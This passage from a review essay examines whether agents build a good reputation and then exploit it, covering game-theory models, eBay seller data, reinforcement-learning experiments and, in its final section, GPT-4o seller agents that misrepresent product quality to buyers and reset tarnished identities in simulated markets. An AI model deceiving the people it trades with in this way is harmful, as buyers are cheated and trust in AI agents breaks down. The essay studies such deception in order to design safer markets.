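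In the 2006 working paper, Liu finds that the cycle occurs in every equilibrium for a wide class of games and several forms of information cost, so customers can't remove it merely by expecting it. If everyone checked far enough back to make fraud unprofitable, the firm would be honest and nobody would have a reason to pay for its history. If nobody checked, the firm would always cheat, and checking would be worth the money. Liu finds that customers instead randomise how much history they buy, but act predictably on what they see.

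### Partners who know and trade anyway

In Liu's model, buyers who discover the fraud stay away. *Limited records and reputation bubbles* (Liu and Skrzypacz, 2014) studies a market in which buyers see the last few periods for free and nothing earlier. A buyer who sees a fraud in that window is certain that the seller is an opportunist, but trust in the seller still grows while the fraud is visible.

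The numbers in this example are invented. A seller earns 1 from an honest sale to a trusting buyer and 3 from a fraud, and wary buyers buy nothing. The seller's discount factor is 0.9, and the public record shows the quality of what it offered in each of the last three periods, whether or not anyone bought. A buyer gains as much from an honest sale as they lose from a fraud, and must decide whether to buy before seeing the quality. Half of all sellers are committed to honesty, and the rest are opportunists. In one equilibrium, buyers and opportunists behave as follows.

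| Most recent fraud on the record | Chance that the buyer trusts the seller | What an opportunist does |
|---|---|---|
| Last period | 37% | honest half the time |
| Two periods ago | 65% | honest half the time |
| Three periods ago | 85% | honest half the time |
| None | 100% | always cheats |

An opportunistic seller with a fraud on its record wants a clean record, because the next buyer will then mistake it for a committed seller. This gives it a reason to deliver good quality now, even to a buyer who knows it is an opportunist, so that buyer can trade with it on fair terms. As its record gets closer to being clean, the seller has less time to wait for the reward for honesty, so it can resist a larger temptation to cheat and buyers can trust it more often.

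The seller is willing to be honest only because it expects to cheat someone later. An informed buyer may foresee this, but deals with the seller only once and has no stake in what happens to the next buyer. Liu and Skrzypacz therefore call this a bubble, which informed buyers benefit from and enlarge at the expense of uninformed buyers who come later.

Even a buyer who understands the cycle is right to trust a clean record. Opportunists in the example seldom manage three honest periods in a row, so they have a clean record in only one period in fifteen, while committed sellers always have one. A clean record therefore comes from a committed seller 15 times in 16. An opportunist's position with a clean record is worth about 13.0, compared with 10 for permanent honesty with everyone's trust, so the cycle is worthwhile for the opportunist in this market even though every buyer understands it.

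The opportunist always cheats when its record is clean, but is willing to be honest one period earlier, when its last fraud is three periods old. The future consequences are the same in both positions, because honesty leads to a clean record and cheating leads to a record with a fresh fraud. The only difference is that the buyer trusts a clean record more, which gives the opportunist more to steal. The cycle therefore depends on the same condition as Mell's cut-off, that an agent gains more by cheating a trusting partner than a wary one.

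### Records without dates

That condition fails in the main example in Pei (2024), *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*. A seller receives an order and either customises the goods or ships standard ones. The buyer either keeps the whole order or returns part of it. Customised goods cost more to make, and the seller loses even more if they are returned, because nobody else wants them. The seller is therefore more tempted to ship standard goods when the buyer is likely to return some of the order than when the buyer trusts the seller. The seller may also be a committed type that always customises.

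Each buyer in this market sees how many times the seller customised in the last K periods, but not the order. Pei compares this to the totals of positive and negative reviews that eBay and other marketplaces show for recent weeks or months. Buyers also don't know how long the market has been running.

Pei proves that an opportunistic seller whose last K actions were all good never does best by shirking and later restoring a clean record. The result holds for any discount factor and any rule buyers use to turn these totals into decisions. Like the last step of the argument about Liu and Skrzypacz's seller, his proof starts from two positions: a clean record, and a record with one bad action that is about to drop out. The seller's next action, whether good or bad, has the same future consequences in both positions.

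Milking a reputation and then restoring it is never the seller's best reply. Suppose the seller shirks when its record is clean but behaves well when the record is nearly clean, with one bad action left. Shirking is less tempting when buyers are trusting, so buyers must trust the seller at least as much with the nearly clean record as with the clean one. They can't tell an old bad action from a fresh one, so they must trust the seller equally at every record with exactly one bad action. The seller then has no reason to finish repairing its record. It can do better either by shirking one period sooner or by always keeping a single bad action on its record.

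An opportunist can still betray a buyer who sees a clean record, but only once, because it never restores its record afterwards. A buyer who doesn't know the date therefore thinks it unlikely that the seller is about to do this. Pei shows that the chance of being let down by a seller with a clean record is at most (1 − β)(1 − p)/p, where p is the initial probability that the seller is committed. At β = 0.95 and p = 0.2, this limit is 20 per cent. Buyers who keep their orders whenever they expect customised goods with a probability of at least 70 per cent will then trust every clean record. A patient seller can therefore secure nearly the payoff of a trusted, honest one, even when buyers see only its last action.

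This market differs from Liu and Skrzypacz's in two ways, so the missing dates can't fully explain the different result. When buyers see dates, they can distrust a seller after a fresh offence and trust it more as the offence ages. That gradual rise in trust draws the opportunist back towards a clean record, and it can't happen when buyers see only totals. But Mell's agent cycles around its cut-off even though its customers know nothing about the order of its actions, because it gains more from cheating those who trust it. Its customers also don't reason about its motives. A seller that takes payment in advance and ships nothing also gains more from cheating trusting buyers, since only they pay. Pei's theorem therefore doesn't rule out that kind of fraud.

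It also does not rule out cheating at regular intervals. Suppose again that buyers want at least a 70 per cent chance of customised goods, and that they see the last four actions. A seller can shirk in every fourth period. Each buyer sees one bad action in four and knows that the seller is an opportunist. But the buyer puts the chance of being the next victim at only about one in four, and so keeps the order. The seller's record is never clean, so it has no positive reputation to restore.

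With only three visible actions, shirking in every third period would raise the chance of shirking to one in three, and buyers would start returning goods. Pei proves that in every equilibrium of this case, a patient seller customises in almost every period. A longer record lets more buyers punish an offence but gives each of them less reason to, which complicates the choice of how much history to show.

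### Occasional betrayal as the best plan

All of these models except Sobel's assume that the agent might be committed to behaving well. Partners might doubt that any such agent exists. In *Trust and betrayals* (2021), Pei drops that assumption. Every possible agent in the model gains by betraying a partner who trusts it, and the agent's only private information is the size of that gain. The best partners can hope for is an agent with little to gain.

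Suppose a betrayal earns any agent 1. An honest deal earns a mildly tempted agent 0.9 and a strongly tempted one 0.5, and partners break even if half the deals are honest. In equilibrium, the mildly tempted agent can't average more than 0.9 per period, which is what it would earn by always being honest. This limits what the strongly tempted agent can earn, because the mildly tempted one could always copy its plan. Under the strongly tempted agent's best plan within this limit, partners trade in about 95 per cent of periods, and the agent betrays them in half of those. It earns 0.71 per period, against 0.5 if it were always honest.

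In the equilibria that are best for a patient agent, its conduct must vary over time. Honest periods strengthen partners' belief that its temptation is small, and betrayals weaken it. The agent betrays often enough to profit but rarely enough that partners keep trading. A long-run mix of honesty and betrayal isn't evidence that partners misunderstand the agent, because they may know the average rate of betrayal and still find the deals worthwhile.

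### What sellers do before they leave eBay

Human sellers on eBay provide some evidence about one-off milking. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed the feedback histories of a panel of sellers. Just before they left the market, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Sellers with a lower reputation were also more likely to leave.

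One would see this if sellers planned their departure and stopped making an effort beforehand, but also if bad feedback drove them out. For example, a seller that fails on one order in twenty throughout its career and quits the first time it gets two bad ratings in a row would last 420 orders on average. About 5 per cent of its ratings would be negative, but its last two always would be, even though its conduct never changed. Sellers who fall ill or run short of money may also ship late and then close, without having intended to cheat anyone.

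Knowing when a seller decided to leave would help separate these explanations. A seller that planned to cheat on its way out would have decided before its service got worse, while a discouraged seller would have decided afterwards. Complaints about unshipped orders after a sudden rise in expensive listings also suggest a final fraud, while complaints about slow deliveries from a seller with fewer and fewer listings look more like a failing business. Average feedback before exit can't distinguish between the two, so it is weak evidence of intent.

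Cabral and Hortaçsu's other findings don't fit a build-then-exploit cycle well. When a seller received its first negative rating, its weekly sales growth fell from 5 per cent to minus 8 per cent, and later negative ratings arrived 25 per cent faster than the first. A seller that repeatedly milked and rebuilt its reputation would have reason to behave better after a fall. In the model Cabral and Hortaçsu proposed in a 2004 version of the paper, a first bad rating reduces what the seller can gain from further effort, so it makes less effort and collects more bad ratings. That seller is also responding to incentives, but a fall in its reputation, rather than a rise, makes its conduct worse.

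The 2004 version also suggests that sellers who leave with poor records may return under a new identity, and that better sellers have more to gain from building a good record through purchases before they start selling. A new seller's high score would then be no evidence that they deliver, and buyers would have to check what the ratings were for.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found better evidence that sellers choose how well to behave. In 2008, eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings, so buyers could complain without fear of retaliation. If poor service had come mainly from sellers who couldn't do better, more candid ratings should have driven more of them out. Sellers did not leave at a higher rate, and Klein and colleagues conclude that the market improved mainly because existing sellers tried harder. Those sellers had evidently been doing less than they could when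 ratings were less informative. However, improvement across a whole market doesn't show whether any of them had timed their lapses for when their scores were good.

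## Do reinforcement-learning agents discover the cycle?

The sellers in the equilibrium models know the market and work out their best plan, and Kerr and Cohen's attackers follow a script. A reinforcement-learning agent has to discover the cycle by trying honesty and cheating and learning from the rewards. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that came close to doing this. It earned more than mutual cooperation yields by periodically defecting against partners in good standing. In other experiments, learners settled on constant behaviour, or the design prevented them from learning to vary their behaviour with their own score.

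### What a learner needs

Most of these experiments use Q-learning. For each action in each situation, the agent keeps an estimate of the immediate profit plus the discounted value of the profits that follow. After acting, it moves that estimate a small step towards the profit it just received plus β times its highest estimate for any action in the new situation.

In the three-score market, where honesty raises the score by one and cheating drops it to 0, the situations are the three scores, so the agent keeps six estimates. With β = 0.9 and enough practice, they settle at these values:

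| Score | Estimate for honesty | Estimate for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.3 | 19.1 |
| 1 | 23.6 | 22.1 |
| 2 | 24.6 | 25.1 |

The agent picks the higher number in each row, so it follows the full cycle by being honest at scores 0 and 1 and cheating at score 2. The two numbers in the last row differ by only 2 per cent, so an agent with noisy estimates may switch back and forth between the cycle and permanent honesty for a long time.

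Learning these values can be slow. Suppose the agent finds out early that cheating at score 1 earns 3, and keeps doing it. It then moves back and forth between scores 0 and 1 and values cheating at score 1 at 15.8. It has never reached score 2, so its estimates there are still zero. If it acts at random one time in twenty, it tries honesty on one visit in forty to score 1. The first trial looks bad because it earns only 1 and leads to a score the agent values at zero. But the agent then cheats at score 2, earns 6 and raises its estimate for that score a little, which makes the next trial look slightly better. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target, honesty at score 1 overtakes cheating after 35 such trials, or about 2,800 periods of trading.

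Four conditions have to hold for the agent to get this far. First, it must see its own score or something that tracks it. Otherwise it has one estimate for honesty and one for cheating, whatever its score. Both include the same future value, so they differ only in immediate profit, and the agent always cheats. In this market, it would be enough for the agent to remember its last two actions, which determine its score. Remembering only the last action would not be enough, because after an honest action the score could be 1 or 2.

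The agent's horizon must also be long enough. When β is below about 0.39, the agent does better by cheating at score 1 than by waiting for score 2, so it learns a shorter and less profitable cycle.

To discover the cycle, an agent must first reach a high reputation score through exploration. In a market that rewards only sellers with ten honest sales in a row, an agent that chooses at random between honesty and cheating completes such a run in about one attempt in a thousand. An agent that already prefers cheating, and is honest one time in forty by accident, would practically never complete one.

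Finally, the agent must connect its losses with the act that caused them. In the three-score market the score falls immediately, so the low value of score 0 counts against cheating. If ratings arrived three periods late, the agent would still be at score 2 after it cheated, and would value cheating at a profit of 6 plus the full value of a perfect score. It would attribute the later fall to whatever it was doing when the ratings came in, and would probably cheat too often to rebuild its score.

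### Choosing partners by their last action

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) studied Q-learners that chose whom to play with. In every round, each agent saw every other agent's most recent action, chose a partner, and played a single prisoner's dilemma with it. Each player scored 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector scored 4 and the cooperator 0. Each agent had one small neural network for choosing partners and another for playing, with a discount factor of 0.99. It acted at random 10 per cent of the time when choosing a partner and 5 per cent when playing.

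The agents first learned to defect, because they chose partners badly and cooperating didn't get an agent chosen more often. By about episode 2,500 they had learned to pick agents that had just cooperated and defect against them. This exploitation fell steeply from about episode 5,000, as cooperators learned to retaliate. More and more agents then played tit-for-tat, copying their partner's last action. By episode 10,000 mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and 90 per cent of the chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game. After about 15,000 episodes the society was mostly cooperative and fairly stable. When Anastassacos and colleagues matched the agents at random instead, the agents learned to defect and kept defecting.

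During the temporary exploitation, defectors used the public record to find agents that were likely to cooperate. A defector did not need a good record to reach a victim, because an agent could not refuse a partner that chose it. This differed from milking because the defectors were not using up their own good reputations.

The design also rules out the cycle, because an agent sees only its partner's last action and so can't behave differently when its own standing is good. It can only learn to always cooperate, always defect, copy that action or do the opposite.

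When a tit-for-tat agent defected against a defector, the defection went on its own record, and others were less likely to choose it in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and earned the most while tit-for-tat was spreading. To someone who saw only the records, a tit-for-tat agent would appear to have cheated from a position of good standing and lost partners as a result, when it had only refused to let a defector exploit it.

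Agents that explored more moved through these phases faster but cooperated less in the end. With too little exploration, agents did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

### New partners without a record

*Defection at First Sight* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) removed the public record. Twenty Q-learners played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, with payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for its victim. After each round, either partner could leave, and both then got new partners at random. New partners knew nothing about each other, but from their second round together, each agent could respond to its partner's last move.

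Within about 100 episodes, the agents learned to defect on first meeting. Most then stayed with their partner anyway, because a new partner would also defect. Over the next several million episodes, they learned to cooperate from the second round onwards and to leave partners who kept defecting. Cooperation levelled off at about 75 per cent, and about a quarter of the agents still changed partners in each round.

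This is the reverse of build-then-exploit, because the agents behave worst towards a partner that knows nothing about them and better once the relationship is under way. With no public record, treating one partner well doesn't help an agent with the next. The initial defection, which Russell and colleagues call a hazing period, discourages agents from leaving because they would have to go through it again with a new partner.

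Hazing must last two rounds to make staying with a partner better than cheating and leaving. If every new pair defects once and then cooperates, an agent that cheats in the second round and leaves earns 1 and then 5 with each partner. Its average is 3, the same as from lasting cooperation. If new pairs defect twice before they cooperate, an agent that cheats in the third round and leaves earns 1, 1 and 5, an average of about 2.3, which is less than it would earn by staying.

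The same researchers derive this minimum in a companion paper, *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026). It models very patient players who follow a fixed sequence of moves and start again whenever their moves differ. The smallest number of opening defections in a stable sequence is the gain from cheating a cooperator divided by the gain from cooperation over mutual defection, plus one, rounded down. For these payoffs it is two. Players in that model imitate successful players instead of using reinforcement learning, but the Q-learners' behaviour was consistent with the result. When Russell and colleagues allowed the Q-learners a separate policy for each of the first three rounds, they mostly defected in the first two, and overall cooperation fell to about 60 per cent.

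These agents could have learned a very short form of build-then-exploit, in which they cooperate at the first meeting, defect in the second round and then leave. Against a partner that defects first and cooperates afterwards, this earns 0 and then 5, an average of 2.5, which is less than they would earn by staying, and the agents did not adopt it. They could not have learned to betray a partner after ten good rounds, because they had a single policy for every round after the second, or after the third in the longer version.

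Some agents learned to defect at the first meeting and leave if the partner had cooperated. This let them exploit one trusting stranger after another, but they hadn't earned that trust, so it doesn't count as milking.

### Why many learners settle on constant behaviour

A good reputation benefits an agent only if others respond to it, and a population of learners may never start responding. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, gave ten Q-learners public reputations of 0 or 1 and matched them at random for 200 encounters per episode. Cooperating lowered an agent's payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by more than 1.

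A central authority updated the reputations by a rule called stern judging. An agent received a 1 if it cooperated with a partner rated 1 or defected against a partner rated 0, and a 0 otherwise. In evolutionary models, where agents copy those who do well, this rule produces 70 to 75 per cent cooperation when the benefit is five times the cost. The Q-learners cooperated barely more than they did under a meaningless rule that gave everyone a 0. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, their cooperation reached only about 40 per cent.

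Most of the agents ended up defecting regardless of their partner's reputation. If everyone does this, a good reputation brings no benefits, so no agent has a reason to earn one or a chance to exploit one. When Anastassacos and colleagues replaced two of the ten learners with fixed agents that cooperated only with partners rated 1, a good rating became useful, and the other eight reliably learned to cooperate in the same way.

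Another remedy was to add a bonus based on how well an agent's strategy would do against itself. This raised cooperation to at most 75 per cent, because some agents treated 1 as the good rating while others treated 0 as good. Combining the bonus with a 5 per cent share of fixed agents raised cooperation to at least 90 per cent.

In this market, the cycle is rule 12 of the 16 possible rules that Anastassacos and colleagues number, which take account of both an agent's own reputation and its partner's. An agent following rule 12 cooperates when its own reputation is 0 and defects when it is 1. Their account of the learning process lists only the partner's reputation among the things an agent responds to. If so, no agent could have learned rule 12. The rule would also have earned less than permanent cooperation. With a benefit of 5 and partners who cooperate only with agents rated 1, permanent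 cooperation earns 4 per round. An agent following rule 12 earns 5 when it defects, then loses 1 restoring its rating while its partner gives it nothing, for an average of 2.

Lin and colleagues explain constant behaviour by what they call the influence attribution problem. When an agent helps or cheats someone, the recipient rates it. The rating changes the agent's score, the score changes how later partners treat it, and their treatment of it changes their own scores. Standard algorithms learn from samples of the rewards at the end of this chain, which also depend on many other things. Because helping also lowers the agent's own reward immediately, the agent can easily get stuck never helping anyone.

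The paper's own method calculates the effect of each link. The agent fits a model of each partner's behaviour from public observations, then works out how a small change in its own conduct would alter its later income.

Suppose the donor loses 1 by giving a full gift and the recipient gains 10, ratings rise in proportion to the gift, the score is an average of ten ratings, and partners give in proportion to the score. An agent that increases its gift by 0.1 loses 0.1 but raises its score by 0.01, so it gains an extra 0.1 from every later partner who sees that score. It therefore comes out ahead from the second such partner on. Multiplying the effects gives this gain directly, whereas an algorithm that learns from samples has to detect a difference of 0.1 among rewards as high as 10.

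In one test, the learner faced a partner that always defected and another that gave more when its own reputation and the learner's were both good. The new method reached 99 per cent of the benchmark payoff, while three standard algorithms settled on nearly constant cooperation and reached between 69 and 80 per cent. When no pair met twice, so that only reputation connected one encounter with the next, the new method dropped to about 80 per cent, and the learner no longer varied the ratings it gave to others.

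A learner may also stay with a constant policy because it has too little data on the alternatives. Once it has settled on cooperating with well-rated partners, nearly all its new experience comes from meeting them, and its estimates for other situations become unreliable. Lin and colleagues addressed this by having the agent act at random before training. Similarly, an agent that has learned to be honest when its score is high seldom finds out what would happen if it cheated then.

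Constant behaviour can also result from successful learning. Against larger groups of stern-judging partners, constant cooperation was close to the best possible policy, and the learner converged on it. A donor saves the same amount by withholding a gift whether or not its partner trusts it. In Mell's model, an agent in this position does best to behave the same way at every reputation.

### Agents paid for their reputation

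Some researchers avoid the credit problem by making reputation part of the reward. Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed agents on a grid where each plays with its four neighbours and then rates them. An agent's reputation is a running average of the ratings it receives, and it can use its own reputation and its neighbours' when choosing how to act. Part of its reward is multiplied by its reputation. If that part is half, an agent with a reputation of 0.2 keeps 60 per cent of what it earns.

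Ren and colleagues report that this method stabilises and increases cooperation. It is a poor test of milking because a bad reputation lowers the agent's reward even if no neighbour reacts to it. In an ordinary market, the agent would lose only the business that others took elsewhere. In Lin and colleagues' donation game, agents trained by this method also settled on constant behaviour.

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with reputation-based adaptive exploration promotes cooperation*, simulated a larger grid of 40,000 Q-learners, again with four neighbours each. Each agent's reward is a weighted sum of its game profit and its reputation, which runs from 0 to 100. Agents can't change partners. How often an agent acts at random depends on how its reputation compares with its neighbours' average. In the versions that produced the most cooperation, agents with better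 reputations than their neighbours acted at random less often. Li and colleagues fixed this link in advance, so the agents don't learn it. When an agent isn't acting at random, it follows learned estimates that depend only on its own last action.

The last action alone is too little information for learning a plan that would pay. In one of their settings, cheating costs a reputable agent three points and each cooperative act restores one. Leaving random acts aside, assume that the neighbours always cooperate, that reputation has a weight of 0.6 in the reward, and that cheating a cooperator pays 1.6 times as much as cooperating with it. The formulas then give the following rewards:

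| Plan | Average reward per round |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5.44 |
| Cheat in every fourth round | 5.62 |
| Cheat in every second round | about 4 |

To cheat in every fourth round, the agent would have to base its choices on a count of its cooperative acts or on its score. If its choices depend only on its last action, it can learn to always cooperate, always defect or alternate, and always cooperating is the best of these.

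Li and colleagues counted the agents of each kind in the population. When cooperation and defection changed reputation by equal amounts, a noticeable share of the agents were defectors with high reputations. These agents might have been in the middle of a cycle or might have defected in a random trial, and the count can't distinguish between the two. When the researchers at least doubled both the penalty for reputable defectors and the reward for disreputable cooperators, nearly all agents with high reputations were cooperators. The agents' estimates also shifted towards repeating their last action, whichever it was, whereas an agent in a build-then-exploit cycle would have to keep switching.

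### A learner that earned more than cooperation pays

Lin and colleagues also tested their method in a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs that Russell and colleagues used: 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The learner played against two fixed opponents that followed stern judging. Players rated each other after every round, and the ratings stayed in a public history. Over ten training runs, the learner earned an average of 3.62 per round. Lin and colleagues explain that the learner periodically defects against partners in good standing and earns 5 before their ratings lower its reputation.

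The average alone supports part of this explanation. Since only cheating a cooperator scores more than 3, the learner must have cheated cooperators in at least 31 per cent of its rounds. At least some of these defections must also have gone unpunished, because if each had led to even one round in which the partner defected, the learner would have scored 5 and then at most 1, and its overall average could not have exceeded 3. A single bad rating evidently did limited damage, as it does to the long records in Gatta and colleagues' model.

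However, the order of events can't be determined from the average. The learner may have built up its reputation, exploited it and rebuilt it, or it may have defected at a steady rate that its partners tolerated, like the best phone seller in Arcaklioglu and Eksin's model. An agent that defected at random in 31 per cent of rounds would earn the same 3.62 if its partners kept cooperating.

This learner also may not have been able to respond to its own reputation. The general model lets agents observe their own reputations, but in the version that Lin and colleagues use to derive their method, an agent chooses its action from its partner's reputation alone. Such a learner might still profit from a good reputation, but it couldn't deliberately time its defections for when its reputation was high. Its opponents did not learn, so they could not become more wary.

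The payoffs may help explain why exploitation appeared in this game. In Mell's model, an agent builds and exploits its reputation only if it gains more by cheating a trusting partner than a wary one. The experiments differ in whether they meet this condition and in what agents can know about their own reputations.

| Experiment | Gain from cheating a trusting partner | Gain from cheating a wary partner | What the agent knows of its own standing | What the agents learned |
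|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners chosen by last action | 1 | 1 | Nothing | Tit-for-tat, after a period of exploitation |
| Ten Q-learners under stern judging | 1 | 1 | Apparently nothing | Mostly constant defection |
| New partners without a record | 2 | 1 | There is no public score | Defection first, cooperation later |
| Grid with reputation in the reward | 0.6 | 0 | Its learned choices depend only on its last action | Mostly to repeat their last action |
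| Prisoner's dilemma with lasting ratings | 2 | 1 | Uncertain | Frequent defection against cooperators |

In the first two experiments, the agents gained no more by cheating a partner who trusted them than by cheating one who didn't. In the next two, the gain from cheating rose with trust, but the agents either had no public score to exploit or could not learn to respond to it. These results are therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learners wouldn't find the cycle in a market that met all the conditions. In the clearest case where the cycle was possible but did not appear, the short betrayal open to Russell and colleagues' agents would have been unprofitable.

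None of these experiments measured the cycle directly. Lin and colleagues report average payoffs for their prisoner's dilemma, and the experiments with Q-learners measured how often agents cooperated or which strategies they used. To show that an agent milks its reputation, a researcher would have to compare how the same trained agent behaves at high and low scores, and then retrain it with the score hidden from its partners.

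## Do language-model agents exploit their good standing?

Unlike a reinforcement learner, a language-model agent can read the rules of a market and work out before its first sale that cheating will hurt it least just before the market closes. In simulated markets and games, these agents cheat often, and many choose an exploitative plan when a researcher offers them one. There is much less evidence that they first build a good reputation and then exploit it. None of the experiments described here compared the same agent's conduct at high and low reputation scores. In several, the cheating began in the first round, before any agent had earned trust.

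### A market with hidden quality

Lei and colleagues put ten sellers and ten buyers, all running on GPT-4o, through ten rounds of trade. Only the seller knows an item's quality before the sale. A high-quality item costs $4 to make and sells for $8. A low-quality item costs $2 to make and sells for $3, or for $8 if the seller advertises it as high quality. Each seller can spend up to $18 on production in a round.

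| How the seller uses its budget | Profit per item | Profit per round |
|---|---|---|
| Four high-quality items, honestly advertised | $4 | $16 |
| Nine low-quality items, honestly advertised | $1 | $9 |
| Nine low-quality items, advertised as high quality | $6 | $54 |

A buyer gains $4 from a high-quality item that is honestly described and loses $4 on a misrepresented item. Buyers rate each purchase with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and after a delay the market shows every seller's running totals. Old ratings count as much as new ones. From a certain round on, a seller can also re-enter the market with a clean record. Lei and colleagues ran each condition five times.

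Every item sold regardless of the seller's rating, so a seller that understood this would have cheated on all of them. Ten such sellers would have earned $5,400 over a run. The GPT-4o sellers earned $1,234 on average in the main ratings-only condition, less than the $1,600 they could have made by spending their full budgets on honest high-quality items. They misrepresented 45.8 items per run, or about 13 per cent of what they sold.

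Lei and colleagues describe the sellers' behaviour as consistent with rational exploitation, but these profits fit that description poorly. The sellers may have held back because they had read in their instructions that a higher rating might attract more buyers, or because OpenAI trained the model to be honest. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it had no version in which sellers knew that ratings were worthless.

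### What the sellers said they would do

In every round, the researchers interviewed each seller about five weaknesses of reputation systems, taken from Kerr and Cohen. This produced 100 answers per run on each weakness.

| Weakness | Sellers choosing the exploitative answer | Situation in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Exit | 100% | This is the last round, and the seller's reputation will be deleted |
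| Identity reset | 63.4% | Past fraud has brought many bad reviews, and the seller can start afresh |
| Early window | 43.4% | The market has just opened, and buyers can't see the seller's history |
| Small deals, then large ones | 23.2% | The seller could cut its prices to gain a high reputation quickly |
| Rating delay | 16.2% | Quality problems can stay hidden for some time |

These percentages depend heavily on the questions. Each question offers two answers, one of which describes an exploitative plan that the seller might not have thought of. In the exit question, that answer also states that the plan's purpose is to maximise profit, which the seller's instructions already name as its sole objective. A seller that follows its instructions will choose this answer every time, so the 100 per cent result is weak evidence of what sellers would plan unprompted.

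Other questions don't quite match the weakness they are meant to measure. The question meant to cover small and large deals is about price cuts rather than deal size, and no seller could cut prices because the market fixed them. In the identity-reset question, sellers are told that they have committed fraud, whether or not they have. In all ten rounds, sellers also answered the question about the market's opening, so nine in ten of those answers came after the opening was over.

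Lei and colleagues kept the interviews out of the sellers' memory, so a question in one round should not have prompted a seller to plan for later rounds. However, alongside the interview results they report 131.6 misrepresented items per run, or 26 per cent of all listings, which is nearly three times the 45.8 in the main comparison. Both figures come from markets with ratings alone, and the paper does not explain the difference.

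Sellers reset their identities 10.6 times per run, or in about one in ten of their turns. The instructions allowed one action per round, so a seller that reset apparently lost that round's sales and gained nothing, because its bad ratings had not been reducing its business. Ratings evidently influenced the sellers' behavior. But a seller that abandons a bad record may have cheated from the start, so resets are weak evidence that it ever had a good reputation to exploit.

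### When the sellers cheated

If sellers were milking their reputations, they would cheat little at first and more once they had good ratings. In the main ratings-only condition, they made 48.2 low-quality items in the first round and between 10 and 13 in each later round. About a third of all the low-quality items in a run appeared before any seller had a rating. This makes it unlikely that most sellers began by building a reputation, although the counts include honestly advertised items and so don't show exactly how many of the early items were fraudulent.

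The sellers' exit answers poorly predicted what they did in the final round. All ten had said they would switch to low quality in a last round, and they were told the current round and the total number of rounds. If they had all switched, round ten would have had no high-quality items. But the average number of high-quality items never fell below 13 in any round, and the number of low-quality items stayed within its usual range.

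Lei and colleagues sorted the sellers' written reasoning into topics and found that sellers who misrepresented an item wrote much more about deception in rounds eight to ten than in earlier rounds. The researchers take this as a sign of exploitation before the market closes, similar to the bad feedback that eBay sellers collect before they leave. But the analysis covers only what sellers wrote when they cheated, so the share about deception could rise without any increase in cheating.

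The item counts and topics don't show how cheating varied with a seller's rating at the time. The simulation records both cheating and ratings, so a researcher could compare them, preferably in a market where buyers have too little money to buy everything. The comparison would also need newer models, since GPT-4o dates from 2024. A version with score decay would be informative too, because all the ratings in this market kept their full weight to the end.

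### Adding a warrant

In a second version of the market, a seller could attach a warrant to an item, staking $8 on the claim that the item was high quality. A buyer who received a low-quality item could challenge the claim for $1. The seller then lost the $8, which turned its $6 profit into a $2 loss. The table gives averages per run, with standard deviations across the five runs.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
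|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented items sold | 45.8 ± 21.5 | 14.0 ± 9.4 |
| Honest high-quality items sold | 216.0 ± 46.0 | 364.6 ± 15.6 |
| All items sold | 357.0 ± 33.5 | 461.6 ± 30.9 |
| Sellers' total profit | $1,234 ± 47 | $1,625 ± 38 |
| Buyers' total gain | $776 ± 259 | $1,485 ± 72 |

The share of misrepresented items fell from about 13 per cent to 3 per cent. Each condition had only five runs, but the difference is about three times its standard error, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

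Buyers bought every listed item in both versions, so trade can only have grown because sellers listed more. Sellers spent about 64 per cent of their production budgets with ratings alone and about 92 per cent with warrants. Lei and colleagues suggest instead that trade grew because buyers saw warrants as a sign of credibility.

Multiplying the number of items of each kind by the profit per item gives exactly the $1,625 in the table, with no deduction for lost warrant stakes. Buyers' gains also match their purchases exactly, with no income from challenges and no challenge fees. Either no buyer challenged a warrant in these runs, or the reported totals leave challenges out.

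If there were no challenges, the threat of losing the stake was enough to deter cheating. But a seller could avoid this threat by leaving the warrant off, and buyers would still buy the item. A seller that understood the market would have done this and kept cheating. The GPT-4o sellers mostly became honest instead, perhaps because the instructions in this version discussed penalties and honest advertising at length. A more capable seller might notice the loophole, so the size of this effect may not carry over to newer models.

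The sellers also responded strongly to other changes in what they read. In further runs, sellers could message each other, and the researchers opened the channel with a notice about higher platform fees, a price war or a loan payment due in seven days. With ratings alone, sellers misrepresented 7.4 to 9.8 items per run under these conditions, far fewer than the 45.8 without messages or pressure, although the researchers had expected financial pressure to encourage fraud. Warrants reduced the number to zero under the fee notice and to 1.0 under the loan notice, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 in the price war.

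An earlier paper, *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025), tested staked claims in a marketplace experiment where language-model sellers faced human buyers. The experiment had 250 human participants and about 5,000 rounds of advertised sales. According to Lei and colleagues, the sellers advertised deceptively when ratings were the only check on them, and warrants reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits. The two studies agree, which is encouraging, but their research teams overlap and used the same warrant design.

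### Experts whom customers can recognise

In Lei and colleagues' market, ratings had no effect on business. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied a market in which sellers could lose customers by cheating them. Four experts, like car mechanics, compete for four consumers over 16 rounds, and all of them run on GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model. Each consumer has a big or a small problem, but only the expert can tell which. A treatment that costs the expert 6 solves either problem, while one that costs 2 solves only the small one. A solved problem is worth 10 to the consumer, and a consumer who stays out of the market gets 1.6.

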